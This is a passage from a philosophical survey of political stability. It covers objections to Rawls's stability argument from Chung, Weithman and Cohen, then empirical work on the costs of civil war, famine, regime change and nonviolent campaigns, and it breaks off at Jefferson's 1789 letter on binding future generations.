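Klosko's objection leaves open how many people without a sense of justice a well-ordered society could include and still remain stable. The ditch example suggests that it could include many, since Ann should comply as long as Ben is more likely than not to do so. Chung (2017), in *The Instability of John Rawls's "Stability for the Right Reasons"*, argues by contrast that an arbitrarily small number of non-compliers can destabilise the society completely if its members fall even slightly short of common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

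The economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 "electronic mail game" shows how such a small gap can matter, and it is easy to adapt to the farmers. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that Ann has no conscience and will certainly defect. That alone would not stop Ben from complying. But suppose also that, if Ann has a conscience, she sends Ben a letter saying so. Each of them automatically confirms every letter that arrives, and 1 per cent of letters go missing.

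1. If Ben gets no letter, either Ann has no conscience (2 per cent) or her letter went missing (0.98 per cent). It is about twice as likely that she has no conscience, so Ben defects.
2. If Ann has written but gets no confirmation, either her letter went missing (1 per cent) or Ben's confirmation did (0.99 per cent). It is slightly more likely that Ben never heard from her and will defect. She needs a better than even chance that he will comply, so she defects too.
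3. If Ben has confirmed Ann's letter but hears nothing more, it is slightly more likely that his confirmation went missing than that her answer did. In that case Ann will defect, so Ben defects.

The same reasoning applies however many letters get through. Ann and Ben can both have a conscience, and each can know that the other has one, but they still defect.

This result is fragile too. If the farmers' guilt from cheating a complier were 4 instead of 3, each would need only a one-in-three chance that the other would comply in order to comply too. Ann would have nearly an even chance in step 2, so she could comply and the chain of doubts would stop. People also seldom reason through more than a few such steps. The example shows that a sense of justice doesn't guarantee stability, but not that a well-ordered society would probably collapse.

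People can tolerate less doubt about one another when they have more to lose. Chung, in *The Well-Ordered Society under Crisis* (2019), models two officials who are rewriting a constitution, one of whom may want to impose their own doctrine on everyone. For a reasonable official, a just outcome is worth *J*, imposing their own doctrine is worth 1, deadlock 0 and subjugation −*S*, where *S* > *J* > 1. Chung shows that reasonable officials will refuse to cooperate once the proportion of unreasonable ones exceeds (*J* − 1)/(*J* + *S* − 1). If *J* is 3, this threshold is one third when *S* is 4 and about 18 per cent when *S* is 9. It is always below half, so justice can fail even when most officials are reasonable.

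That conclusion assumes that the harm of subjugation outweighs the benefit of justice. This is reasonable when a constitution is at stake and mistakes are hard to undo, but much less so for everyday duties such as paying taxes, where someone who complies alone loses only some money.

Rawls hoped that public reason would help assure citizens of one another's commitment to justice. They would show this commitment by discussing fundamental political questions in terms that others can accept. Chung replies that such talk does not provide assurance, because a would-be tyrant can use the same language. *Public Reason's Chaos Theorem* contains a related objection, that public reason leaves enough questions open for people to argue for whatever suits their private interests. Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich suggest a signal that takes more effort. A Christian who learns Hinduism, and then defends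 a just policy to a Hindu in Hindu terms, gives better evidence of good faith. Chung finds that this can work in his model, though the model also has many equilibria in which the signal does no better than public reason.

### When citizens disagree about justice itself

Rawls eventually conceded that citizens would disagree about justice as well as religion. He thought an overlapping consensus was more likely to form around a family of liberal conceptions of justice than around justice as fairness alone. These conceptions all protect familiar rights and liberties, give them special priority and guarantee everyone adequate means to use them. They differ on matters such as how high the guaranteed minimum should be.

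Weithman argues that this concession opens a gap in Rawls's theory. Rawls relied on a Nash equilibrium, in which each citizen supports justice as fairness because the others do. But if citizens can act on several conceptions of justice, change their minds and strike compromises, they cannot easily work out their best reply to everyone else. Ten voters choosing among three conceptions can combine their votes in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways.

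He therefore proposes a weaker requirement, which he takes from the economists Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull. A set of choices is "closed under rational behaviour", or CURB, if people who expect everyone else to choose from within the set have no reason to choose outside it. Suppose voters choose among a high-tax liberal conception, a low-tax liberal conception and a theocracy. A voter may switch between the liberal options as she hears what others intend. The liberal pair is a CURB set if she never has reason to vote for theocracy when she expects everyone else to vote for a liberal option. Policy may then change from year to year while the society remains liberal.

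This changes what has to be stable. Weithman pictures a society's justice as a point in space, with one coordinate each for liberty, opportunity and the guaranteed minimum. Rawls first wanted a society to stay at one point or return to it, but on the revised view it only has to stay within a small region around that point. Alex Schaefer has argued that free societies are too dynamic to settle at any fixed point of justice. Ingham and Wiens, in *The Stability of the Just Society*, reply that Schaefer's argument would count equally against the robust dynamic processes he prefers. Weithman's region allows some of the movement that Schaefer emphasises, but not a drift out of liberalism.

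Weithman admits that naming the right kind of equilibrium doesn't show that citizens would have the desires it requires. The set of all possible votes is trivially closed, and a set of theocratic votes could be closed too if enough people wanted to conform. He suggests that a liberal society would be stable if its citizens all wanted to live on terms of reciprocity, which others could reasonably accept and which benefit everyone. But he calls this "hardly a foregone conclusion" and leaves it to civic education and public policy to bring it about.

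His proposal also does little to answer Chung. In the ditch example, mutual compliance is a CURB set once both farmers have a conscience. This is because each should comply if certain that the other will, but the missing letters remove that certainty.

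## Can a just society be fragile? Cohen's objection to Rawls

Chung and Klosko doubt that people would keep to Rawls's principles in the way he hoped. G. A. Cohen thought that such a failure would not show that the principles were wrong. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), he argued that Rawls had confused justice with the best rules for running a society. If people would not freely keep to a conception of justice, that may be a good reason not to base institutions on it, but Cohen denied that it makes the conception any worse as an account of justice.

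The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had made a milder point in 1990, granting that stability has some value but saying it was "not the be-all and end-all of the theory of justice", as Taylor (2022) reports in *Stability, Autonomy, and the Foundations of Political Liberalism*. Rawls could accept this, since he never claimed that stability was decisive, but he could not accept Cohen's view that stability has no weight at all in determining what justice is.

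### Principles and the rules a society adopts

In his first objection, Cohen distinguished principles of justice from what he called rules of regulation. People choose rules of regulation, such as a tax code, for many reasons, including cost and how long the rules are likely to last. They consult principles of justice when making that choice, but they don't choose the principles themselves. Rawls derived his principles from a choice made in the original position, so Cohen thought they were bound to mix justice with other values.

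Estlund (2016) simplifies one of Cohen's examples in *G. A. Cohen's critique of the original position*. Suppose a government compensates homeowners for storm damage. Full compensation would be unfair to owners who bought shutters while their neighbours relied on the government. If claimants must pay the first $200 themselves, fewer people will be careless, but some will still find it cheaper to do nothing. Inspectors could assess how well each owner had prepared, but at enormous expense. Cohen thought that inspection would be the fairest scheme, and that a sensible government might still choose the $200 rule to save money, even though the saving would not make that rule any fairer.

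Cohen thought that stability does not in itself make an arrangement more just. Suppose that justice requires equal pay for equally demanding work, but that skilled workers would resent equal pay and vote it out after ten years, leaving a very unequal society for the next forty. A compromise would last all fifty years. If equal pay scores 10 a year for justice, the unequal society 2 and the compromise 7, then the compromise scores 350 in total and equal pay followed by the unequal society scores 180. Someone who cared only about justice could therefore prefer the compromise, even though it would be less just than equal pay for the first ten years. They would value its stability as a means to more justice later.

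Estlund accepts that cost and stability would influence the parties in the original position, but he finds little argument for Cohen's claim that these values lie outside justice. Cohen reasoned that distributive justice compares what different people get, so a theory that also counts overall cost departs from justice in at least one way. Estlund compares this to arguing that pumpkin pie is less of a pie because a crust is part of what makes something a pie and pumpkin contains no crust. A conception of justice can compare people's shares and also take other things into account.

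This reply shows that stability could belong to justice, but not that it does. Cureton, in *Justice and the crooked wood of human nature*, offers a reason to think it does. He reads Rawls as treating social justice as whatever gives people who disagree about religion and morality a shared standpoint for settling their competing claims. A standard that most citizens rejected, or had never heard of, could not do this. In *The Stability or Fragility of Justice* (2023), Japa Pallikkathayil likewise argues that Cohen's objections largely fail if one grants Rawls's view that the purpose of principles of justice is to specify fair terms of cooperation.

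In an online discussion of *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)* (Mandle 2009), the philosopher Chris Bertram described how he thought Cohen would object to Rawls. On this account, Rawls sets out to find fair terms, but his procedure gives up some fairness for stability and publicity. That may be a good trade, but those who make it should admit that the result is less fair.

One of Cohen's examples helps show where the two sides disagree. Manna falls from heaven, and a group of people share it equally because they think that is right. One day an extra piece lands on Jane's plot. She cannot move it, and she thinks it unfair to have more than the others for no good reason, so she destroys it. Cohen calls her "a remarkably just person". Mandle changes the story so that everyone lives in complete isolation, although Jane somehow knows that she has received more. He thinks she would then be foolish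 to destroy it, because people who cannot interact have no use for principles of justice.

If Jane, even in isolation, still has a reason of justice to destroy the manna, then justice is a pattern of shares, and whether people would keep to it is a separate question. If she has no such reason, justice may instead concern the terms on which people deal with one another, and it becomes natural to ask whether they could keep to those terms.

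The disagreement could affect what a society owes its members. Cohen would say that society has done an injustice, though for a good reason, to a worker who would have earned more under equal pay than under the compromise. If the compromise was the fairest arrangement that people could freely sustain, a follower of Rawls might say that she has no complaint of justice. A society that had treated her unjustly might owe her some compensation, even if it had no better option.

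### A just society that may not last

Cohen's second objection is that people can coherently say that a society is just but may soon stop being just. If a society had to be stable to be just, he argued, there would be something confused about asking whether a just society would last. Yet Rawls spent the last part of *A Theory of Justice* on that question.

Pallikkathayil replies that Rawls's requirement concerns ideal conditions, so actual just institutions can be fragile. For example, after the American Civil War, constitutional amendments promised black citizens the equal protection of the laws and gave black men the vote. White southerners who had grown up under slavery used violence and fraud to regain power, and in 1877 the federal government withdrew its protection from the last southern governments that depended on black votes. This failure did not make equal citizenship less just.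 Rawls could agree, because his requirement concerns how people would behave if they had grown up under just institutions that everyone accepted, and nobody in South Carolina had grown up under such institutions.

This answers the objection for real societies, but Cohen's question also makes sense for ideal ones. Suppose that children in a well-ordered society learned to care about justice, as Rawls predicted, and then tired of it in middle age. It would be natural to say that their society had been just until then.

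A defender of Rawls can reply that a question may make sense even when the nature of the thing settles the answer. People could sensibly ask whether the morning star was the evening star, and astronomers learned only by observation that both were Venus. So the fact that people understand Cohen's sentence shows, at most, that stability is not part of what the word "just" means, which leaves open whether it is part of what justice is. To rule that out, Cohen has to rely on his distinction between principles and rules.

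Weithman (2024), in *Rescuing justice and stability*, defends Rawls in another way against Cohen's claim that stability is "alien" to justice. Weithman argues that the two are connected, but only because Rawls's arguments for the stability of a just society were more limited and tentative than Rawls acknowledged. Cohen thought Rawls's theory could not allow the arguments to be so limited. If Weithman is right that it can, a follower of Rawls can consistently question whether a just society would last.

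The defence weakens Rawls's argument against restricted utility, the more moderate form of utilitarianism. That argument relied heavily on stability, so it becomes weaker the more tentative his case is that a society governed by his own principles would last. Weithman thinks it is useful in practice to know the limits of Rawls's arguments, because they show where today's unjust societies need strengthening. Cohen could welcome this advice without changing his mind about what justice is.

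### Are the principles at fault, or the people?

Cohen's third objection is that when people are unwilling to keep to a principle, the fault may be theirs. An examiner does not improve a test by making it easier for students who keep failing. Cureton illustrates this with the Corwin Amendment of 1861, which would have protected slavery in the states where it already existed. Lincoln was prepared to accept it, and he may have been right to make concessions in the hope of avoiding war, but the slaveholders' threats had no bearing on whether slavery was unjust.

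Estlund calls such obstacles "bad facts". He thinks they pose a separate problem for Rawls, even if cost and practicality do belong to justice. Suppose the parties in the original position reject an arrangement as too expensive, but it is expensive only because people are selfish or bigoted. It seems odd for principles of justice to accommodate those vices.

Estlund suggests that Rawls might reply that he assumes everyone will comply with the principles, which removes the vices that matter most. That reply works while the parties are choosing principles, but not for the stability test, which concerns whether people would go on complying. Rawls does exclude some bad facts from the test by supposing that citizens grew up under just institutions, since many people learn bigotry from their society. But any selfishness that survived such an upbringing would still count, and Cohen thought it should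 have no influence on what justice requires.

Pallikkathayil answers that terms nobody could willingly keep are not fair terms of cooperation. Suppose a rule required parents to care for every child in the country exactly as they care for their own. If no one could live by it without resentment, even after the best possible upbringing, people would keep it only under threat. Rawls held that citizens who propose fair terms must reasonably think that others could reasonably accept them, and not just because someone has power over them. Anyone proposing this rule could hardly think that. Cohen could still call the rule just and blame everyone for failing to live up to it, but it would be useless as a basis for cooperation.

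A remark near the end of *A Theory of Justice* gives Pallikkathayil a doubt about her own reply. Rawls admits that even a well-ordered society may contain people for whom being just is not a good, given their other aims and the peculiarities of their character. He thinks others may still require them to comply and punish them if they don't. He adds that one can say of such people only that "their nature is their misfortune".

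Rawls does not conclude that his principles are unfair to these people. If terms can be fair to someone who cannot willingly keep them, it is hard to see why they should stop being fair when more people are like him. If nine hundred citizens in a thousand had this misfortune instead of one, each of them would be in the same position as that one. Rawls thought that such a society would be less stable and that penalties would have to play a larger part in it, but he did not say that its principles would be less just.

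If nobody could willingly keep the terms, a defender of Rawls can fairly deny that they are terms of cooperation. In less extreme cases, the defender seems to adjust the principles for a large group whose nature makes them hard to follow, while treating a small group with the same nature as unlucky. Cohen has the better of the argument here, because the number of people who share a trait seems a poor guide to whether a demand on each of them is fair.

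### Principles that citizens must not know

If willing compliance were enough, a government could obtain it by deceiving people. In Plato's *Republic*, philosophers ought to rule because they are philosophers, but ordinary citizens would never accept that reason. Plato therefore recommends telling them a myth that those who are fit to rule have gold in them. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick feared that most people would make mistakes calculating what would maximise happiness. He thought they should learn simpler rules, while an "enlightened few" knew the theory behind them. Neither man saw the public's unfitness to be trusted with his theory as an objection to it.

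Taylor uses these examples to show that Rawls's requirement needs a defence, since serious philosophers have done without it. Cohen himself could still think that governments should be open about their principles, because deception is wrong or because people would discover it, while denying that openness is part of distributive justice.

The problem with Plato's city is that its citizens would reject their order if they knew the real reasons for it. Taylor bases his own defence on this kind of concern. People grow up under institutions they did not choose, and these help form their characters before they can judge the institutions. A right to emigrate does not change this. According to Rawls, the most freedom people can have under such institutions is to accept their principles after reflection. He calls this political ideal full autonomy. It also requires, among other things, that the principles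 protect basic liberties and that the public can know the whole justification for them.

Taylor says that principles satisfy the "stability condition" if citizens who had grown up in a society well ordered by them would all endorse them freely and on reflection. His argument runs as follows:

1. Free people will disagree about religion and morality, so only a political liberalism can satisfy the stability condition. A political liberalism protects basic liberties and does not rest on any one religious or philosophical doctrine.
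2. Citizens can have full autonomy only if their principles satisfy the stability condition.
3. People ought to accept the principles that allow citizens of a well-ordered society to have full autonomy.
4. People therefore ought to accept a political liberalism.

Taylor assumes the first premise, which Klosko and Chung would dispute. The second follows from what he means by full autonomy, because citizens who reject the principles that shaped them are at odds with part of themselves. But someone who agrees with Cohen can value autonomy and still reject the third. Just as a false diagnosis may be easier to live with than a true one, the principles people can live with freely may not be the ones they have most reason to accept.

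Taylor therefore adds a claim, called Harmony, that these are the same principles. He argues that the principles people have most reason to accept are those they would accept if they were fully informed, reasoned well, and were free of other distortions of judgment. He thinks citizens of a politically liberal society would be in that position. They would know the whole case for their principles and be free to question it. Their upbringing would influence them, but every upbringing does that, and this one would develop their ability to reason.

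These citizens' endorsement of their principles does not show that the principles are correct. In Rawls's test, citizens set aside their desire to be just and ask whether keeping it would serve their other aims. Taylor compares them to a woman who wants above all to help the man she loves and asks whether her devotion is ruining her life. If she finds that it is not, she has learned that loving him is good for her, but not that he deserves her love. In the same way, citizens may find that living by their principles suits them very well even if the principles are mistaken.

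Suppose also that a society governed by restricted utility gave its children the same liberties, published all its reasons and won their free endorsement. By Taylor's reasoning, its principles would have as good a claim to acceptance as Rawls's, though the two conceptions differ on how much the worst-off should have. Taylor concludes only that people should accept *a* political liberalism, so he can accept this result. But then his argument cannot settle Cohen's dispute with Rawls about distribution.

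Even if Harmony is true, stability may be a sign that principles are correct rather than part of what makes them correct. When several careful surveyors measure a field and get the same result, their agreement is good evidence of its size, but the field would be the same size if they had disagreed. Cohen could accept that well-informed people raised in freedom would tend to recognise justice, but he would add that they endorse the principles because the principles are right. Taylor calls his case for Harmony provisional. He would need to show that endorsement helps to make principles correct before he could use Harmony to argue that stability is part of justice.

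### Part, companion or rival

Whether stability is part of justice depends on whether it means the durability of actual institutions or citizens' free acceptance of principles in a well-ordered society. Durability often competes with justice, as it did when Lincoln considered protecting slavery to hold the country together. It can also serve justice, as when the compromise over pay kept a worse arrangement from taking over. Rawls's argument does not make durability part of justice, since he and Cohen can agree that a just government might soon fall.

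The Kantian account is an exception because it treats assurance as part of having a right. But it concerns the danger that some people pose to others, and it would hold whichever principles of distribution were correct.

Free acceptance has a better claim to be part of justice, at least where the state uses force. Isolated Jane can live by whatever pattern of shares she thinks right without anyone else's agreement, but citizens must obey a common law on pain of punishment. If they could not accept its principles even with the best upbringing and full information, they have a complaint against those who impose it, and it seems reasonable to call this a complaint of justice. Cohen can reply that the complaint concerns the use of power and does not change what counts as a fair division of goods. He was probably right about the division of goods, but Rawls meant his principles to govern the use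 of power as well.

This still does not make stability itself a part of justice. Citizens' ability to accept the principles protects them from the complaint, and they could accept them even in a society too weak to recover from an invasion or a famine. A society whose members accept its principles will usually recover more easily from internal quarrels, because more of them will defend it. Its stability is then an effect of something that justice requires. Cohen could also value that stability as an end, just as he wanted to preserve other valuable things that already exist, without changing his view of what makes the society just.

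## What stability and breakdown have cost and secured

People who value stability as a means need to know what it brings, and so do people who value it as an end, because they have to weigh it against other goods. Hobbes claimed that no harm a government does to its people as a whole compares with civil war, while Locke thought absolute rulers were more dangerous. Researchers have since collected figures on wars, revolts and changes of government. Many of these figures concern income, which is easier to measure than fear or freedom.

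### Civil war

In *Civil War* (2010), Christopher Blattman and Edward Miguel estimated that a third of all nations had suffered a civil war in the previous half-century, counting only conflicts with more than 1,000 battle deaths in a single year. A fifth had been through at least ten years of civil war. James Fearon and David Laitin counted about 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 and conservatively estimated that they killed 16.2 million people, about five times as many as wars between states. Such totals are rough because records are worst where the fighting is heaviest.

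Battle deaths are only part of the harm war does. *Development Consequences of Armed Conflict* (Gates, Hegre and colleagues, 2012) estimates that a medium-sized conflict, with 2,500 battle deaths, raises infant mortality by 10 per cent and undernourishment by 3.3 per cent, shortens life expectancy by about a year, and deprives a further 1.8 per cent of the population of drinkable water. In a country of ten million people, those deaths would be one person in 4,000, whereas the fall in life expectancy is an average over everyone. This fits Hobbes's account, in which war does much of its damage by stopping people from working.

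Paul Collier estimated in 1999 that civil war typically cuts a country's growth by 2.2 per cent a year, as Dunne and Tian report in *Costs of civil war and fragile states in Africa*. At that rate, a seven-year war would leave income about 14 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Such estimates are difficult mainly because poverty also makes war more likely, so the economy of a country at war may have done poorly anyway. Dunne and Tian tried to separate the two effects statistically and found even larger losses, especially in fragile states.

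The economic damage may not be permanent. According to a summary by the research service GSDRC, *Development Consequences of Armed Conflict*, there is some evidence that average income catches up within a decade of a war's end, probably with the help of foreign aid. The deaths are permanent, and Hobbes was right to think civil war a disaster. But his argument also requires bad government to be much less harmful than civil war.

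### Famine under a government that survived

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 is strong evidence against that premise. Estimates of the death toll run from about 15 million to 45 million, and many demographers put it near 30 million. If that is right, the famine killed nearly twice as many people as Fearon and Laitin attributed to all the civil wars of half a century, even though China's government never lost control. The comparison is rough, because the famine figure counts all deaths above the normal number, while the civil war figure counts only deaths caused directly by war.

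The famine followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise the countryside. Local officials reported enormous harvests to please their superiors, and the state took grain based on those reports. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people who shared Peng's doubts, and the worst year of the famine followed. The leadership's ability to recover quickly from Peng's challenge helped to prolong the policy.

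A defender of stability can answer that the policy caused the deaths, and that most stable governments do not starve their subjects. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. China also had terrible famines when it was divided and at war, so the party's fall might have brought another. These replies are reasonable, but they conflict with Hobbes's premise because they make the value of stability depend on what kind of order is stable.

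### Changes of government

Milder disturbances may do harm too. *Political Instability and Economic Growth* (Alesina, Ozler and colleagues, 1992; journal article 1996) covers 113 countries between 1950 and 1982. It defines instability as the propensity of the executive to change, by election or coup. Investors who cannot predict the next government's policies may wait or send their money abroad, and a government that expects to lose power may leave debts for its successor. Since slow growth can also bring down governments, the paper estimates the effect of instability on growth and the effect of growth on instability together.

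They found that annual growth was 1.4 percentage points lower for each one-unit rise in their index of this propensity. Such a rise would take a country's chance of a change in any year from the average of 28 per cent to roughly 66 per cent. Growth in the sample averaged only 2.4 per cent a year, so the effect is large, though it is less certain when they leave out the 1950s.

The study's main weakness is that it counts changes of government as instability. Industrial countries changed governments in 39 per cent of years and African countries in only 21 per cent, but Denmark was not less stable than Uganda. Alesina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only coups and transfers of power to a different party or coalition, and again found slower growth. They also assumed that the next government would on average be no more competent than the present one. That is sensible across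 113 countries, but a reformer usually thinks the next government in her own country would be more competent.

Aisen and Veiga (2013), in *How does political instability affect economic growth?*, also found that instability harms growth, using data from up to 169 countries over five-year periods from 1960 to 2004. They attributed most of the harm to slower productivity growth, and less of it to lower investment and schooling.

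Matta, Bleaney and Appleton (2021), in *The Economic Impact of Political Instability and Mass Civil Protest*, examined whether countries later recover what they lose, which neither of these analyses shows. They compared each country in crisis with a weighted average of other countries whose income had followed the same path beforehand. They looked at coups, major constitutional changes and major government crises between 1970 and 2011, leaving out cases in which a war or natural disaster might have caused the losses.

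In 32 crises with strikes, riots or large demonstrations, average income was 4.3 per cent lower than the twin's in the first year. The gap was 13.5 per cent after five years, though by then only 19 cases remained. In eight crises without mass protest, there was no clear loss. Protest may do the damage itself, by closing factories and frightening investors, or it may be a sign of a deep crisis.

Portugal and Spain, whose dictatorships both ended in the 1970s, are among the 32. Over the following five years, income averaged about 7 per cent below the estimate of what it would otherwise have been in Portugal, and about 13 per cent below in Spain. Few people in either country now think that ending the dictatorship was a mistake. Five years is too short a period to judge a change of regime, and income is too narrow a measure.

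### Growth after democratisation

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 to examine how a country's income in a given year related to whether it was a democracy. They allowed for the country's lasting characteristics and events that affected every country. They also allowed for its income in the previous four years, because countries often democratise during a slump and the recovery might otherwise look like a benefit of democracy.

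Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that a country that becomes a democracy has about 20 per cent higher income per person after 25 years than one that does not, which is only about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) points out that democracies in the sample were about four times as rich as other countries, so democracy explains very little of the gap. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that democracy helps by encouraging investment, schooling and economic reform, and by reducing social unrest.

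This seems to conflict with the earlier work, since Alesina and colleagues found no difference in growth between democracies and other regimes, and Aisen and Veiga thought democracy might slightly slow growth. The results differ partly because the later authors accounted more carefully for what happens to income just before a transition. A country could also lose by changing its government often and still gain by becoming a democracy once.

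Recent reassessments support the finding in part. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) uses newer statistical methods and finds very similar estimates of democracy's immediate effect. However, *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) shows that the early gains overlap with changes in countries' foreign alignments. When eastern European countries became democracies, for example, they also turned towards the West. A separate effect of democracy appears more gradually. When economists let the effect differ from country to country, the average gain is closer to 10 per cent than 20.

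More generally, there may be too few countries and transitions to measure such effects reliably. Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, counts more than 1,100 cross-national studies of democracy's effects published since 2000. Using simulations, Doucette found that such studies often could not detect an effect of realistic size, and that statistically significant results may be far too large or have the wrong sign. The 20 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that democratisation does not usually make a country poorer than that it makes one richer by a particular amount.

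### Can a good order last too long?

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that long stability slows growth, even in democracies, because it gives trade unions, cartels and professional associations time to accumulate. Such groups take years to organise, since everyone in the trade benefits whether or not they help.

Most lobbies gain more by claiming a larger share of the country's income than by helping to increase it. If a lobby's members earn 1 per cent of national income, they bear about 1 per cent of any loss they cause, so a tariff that brings them $1 million benefits them unless it costs the country more than $100 million. Olson thought this explained why West Germany and Japan, where dictatorship, defeat and occupation had destroyed many old organisations, grew so much faster than Britain after 1945.

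West Germany and Japan were also rebuilding from ruins with skilled workforces, so they would have grown fast in any case. Switzerland has had a stable constitution since 1848 and is among the richest countries in the world. In the 1980s, British governments greatly reduced the power of the trade unions through ordinary laws. If Olson is right about interest groups, his theory is a reason to keep economic arrangements open to change, but hardly to welcome the fall of a constitution.

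### Somalia without a state

The collapse of a state tests Hobbes's theory more directly. In January 1991 rebels overthrew Siad Barre, who had ruled Somalia for 21 years, and no group managed to replace his government. *Better off stateless* (Leeson 2007) compared 18 measures of welfare in the last years of Barre's rule with the same measures between 2000 and 2005, and found that 14 had improved. Infant mortality fell from 152 to 115 per thousand births, and life expectancy rose from 46 to about 48 years. Adult literacy, school enrolment and recorded income fell, but Leeson argues that foreign aid and false production reports had inflated the earlier income figure.

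Barre depended on foreign aid rather than on his subjects' prosperity, unlike the rulers Hobbes had in mind. In 1987 aid paid for more than 70 per cent of the Somali state's operating budget. By the end of the decade the army and administration took 90 per cent of the state's regular spending. Barre also set the clans against one another, so his government was partly responsible for the violence that followed its fall.

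Leeson acknowledges that the comparison leaves out 1991 and 1992, when civil war and drought killed about 300,000 people. This is a serious omission, because even if Somalis were better off by 2000, those deaths were part of the harm caused by the state's collapse.

The figures are also unreliable. They show the share of babies with low birth weight falling from 16 per cent to 0.3 per cent, which would be far lower than in any rich country. In *Somalia after state collapse*, Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh likewise found that Somalia's economy improved relative to those of other African countries while the country was stateless, but they advise extreme caution about all the data.

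It is also unclear whether statelessness caused Somalia's improvement. Leeson points out that Somalia did better than its neighbours on most of the measures available for comparison. But Ethiopia, which had a government throughout, improved more in life expectancy, infant mortality and sanitation. Money from Somalis abroad also helped Somalia. And clan elders still settled disputes by customary law, so the country was never in the condition Hobbes described. The best conclusion is that a sufficiently predatory government may be no better than weak customary order once the fighting has stopped.

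### Peaceful and violent campaigns

The harm done in ending a regime depends partly on whether its opponents use violence. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or free a territory. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones, according to the biographical article *Erica Chenoweth*. Peaceful movements attract more people, and soldiers are less willing to shoot at unarmed crowds. Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports that mass killings occurred in 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 68 per cent of violent ones between 1955 and 2013.

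Chenoweth's later count, in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), includes 325 nonviolent campaigns and 303 armed ones. Success has become rarer, and both methods now usually fail, though nonviolence still succeeds more often. In the Weatherhead Center interview *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth said that preliminary figures up to 2017 put the recent nonviolent success rate at 33 per cent. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* gives success rates since 2010 of less than 34 per cent for nonviolent revolutions and 8 per cent for violent ones.

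The rates do not show that a violent campaign would have done better if it had stayed peaceful. People may take up arms because the regime shoots peaceful protesters, and violent movements may then fail more often because they face harsher opponents. A campaign also counts as a success if it achieved its aim, whatever followed, so the mostly unarmed movement that brought down the Shah of Iran in 1979 counts as one even though another authoritarian government replaced him.

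### A break-even calculation

A simple formula, offered here only as an illustration, shows how these facts bear on Hobbes's argument. Suppose that breaking with a regime costs *C*, succeeds with probability *p*, and if it succeeds improves life by *g* a year for *N* years. The attempt pays if

*p* × *g* × *N* > *C*.

If *C* is 60, *g* is 4 and *p* is one half, the expected gain is 2 a year, so the improvement must last more than 30 years to outweigh the cost. A cost of 60 is plausible if the units are percentages of a year's income. The average losses that Matta and colleagues found for crises with mass protest add up to about 56 over the first year and the next five.

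The next table keeps *C* at 60 and *g* at 4 and uses the success rates from the campaigns. Using the same *C* for every campaign makes the violent ones look better than they should, since their *C* is usually higher.

| Type of campaign | Success rate | Years needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent, 1900–2006 | 53 per cent | about 28 |
| Nonviolent, since 2010 | 34 per cent at most | at least 44 |
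| Violent, 1900–2006 | 26 per cent | about 58 |
| Violent, since 2010 | 8 per cent | about 188 |

Hobbes would dispute every input, because he thought that civil war was far worse than this, that a change of government would bring little improvement, and that rebels would probably fail. If *C* were 600 and *g* only 0.4, the expected gains would take 3,000 years to match the losses, even with *p* at one half. Locke would put *g* much higher. If *g* were 40 a year and *C* were 60 again, three years would be enough. In any case, Hobbes would not want subjects to do the calculation for themselves.

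Stability affects the result through *N*. The improvement lasts only as long as the new order does, so a reformer has reason to want that order to be stable. But the improvement counts only for as long as the old regime would otherwise have survived. If a dictatorship would have collapsed peacefully in ten years, a successful revolt gains ten years of better government, not thirty. The longer a bad regime would last, the stronger the case for accepting losses to end it.

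The formula also understates the cost of revolt. It assigns the same cost to success and failure, although a regime that survives may take revenge. If failure costs a further 40, the expected cost rises to 80 and the break-even point to 40 years. Economists also often give later benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the original break-even point of 30 years becomes about 78, and at 4 per cent the attempt never breaks even.

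A more serious omission is who is harmed and who gains. Someone who dies in the first month gets none of the improvement, and people born twenty years later may enjoy it without having risked anything. The average also hides differences within a generation. A gain of 4 for everyone counts the same as a gain of 40 for a persecuted tenth of the population and nothing for the rest. Martin Luther King Jr. would hardly have accepted that black citizens should wait until the average was in their favour, and Kant would have rejected the calculation altogether.

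The calculation also counts stability only as a means. Someone who values the stability of every political order as an end would add something to *C* for the loss of the old order's stability, even if that order was a tyranny. Someone who holds the conditional view would do so only if the old order was just.

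## How far one generation may bind the next

A reformer who has sacrificed much for a better order will want it to last, and may try to entrench it by making it harder to change than an ordinary law. Entrenchment is different from stability, which is an order's ability to recover from disturbances. New Zealand's parliament can alter nearly all of its constitution by a simple majority, yet the country has never had a coup. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, declared the union perpetual and required every state to agree to any amendment. Bryant (2003) recounts in *Stopping Time* that proposals for reform kept failing under this rule. The Philadelphia convention of 1787 finally disregarded it and decided that nine states could establish a new constitution among themselves.

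A person can value a political order's stability and still oppose entrenching it. Peter Suber writes in *Amendment* that if people cannot legally change a constitution, it fits their circumstances less and less, and the risk of revolution grows. He also warns that a majority briefly taken with a new idea may sweep away a constitution's principles if it is too easy to change.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

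In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wrote to James Madison asking whether one generation has a right to bind another. His letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, starts from the premise that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and enjoy its fruits while they live. The idea was familiar at the time (Sloan 1993, *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*), but Jefferson drew a radical conclusion from it.

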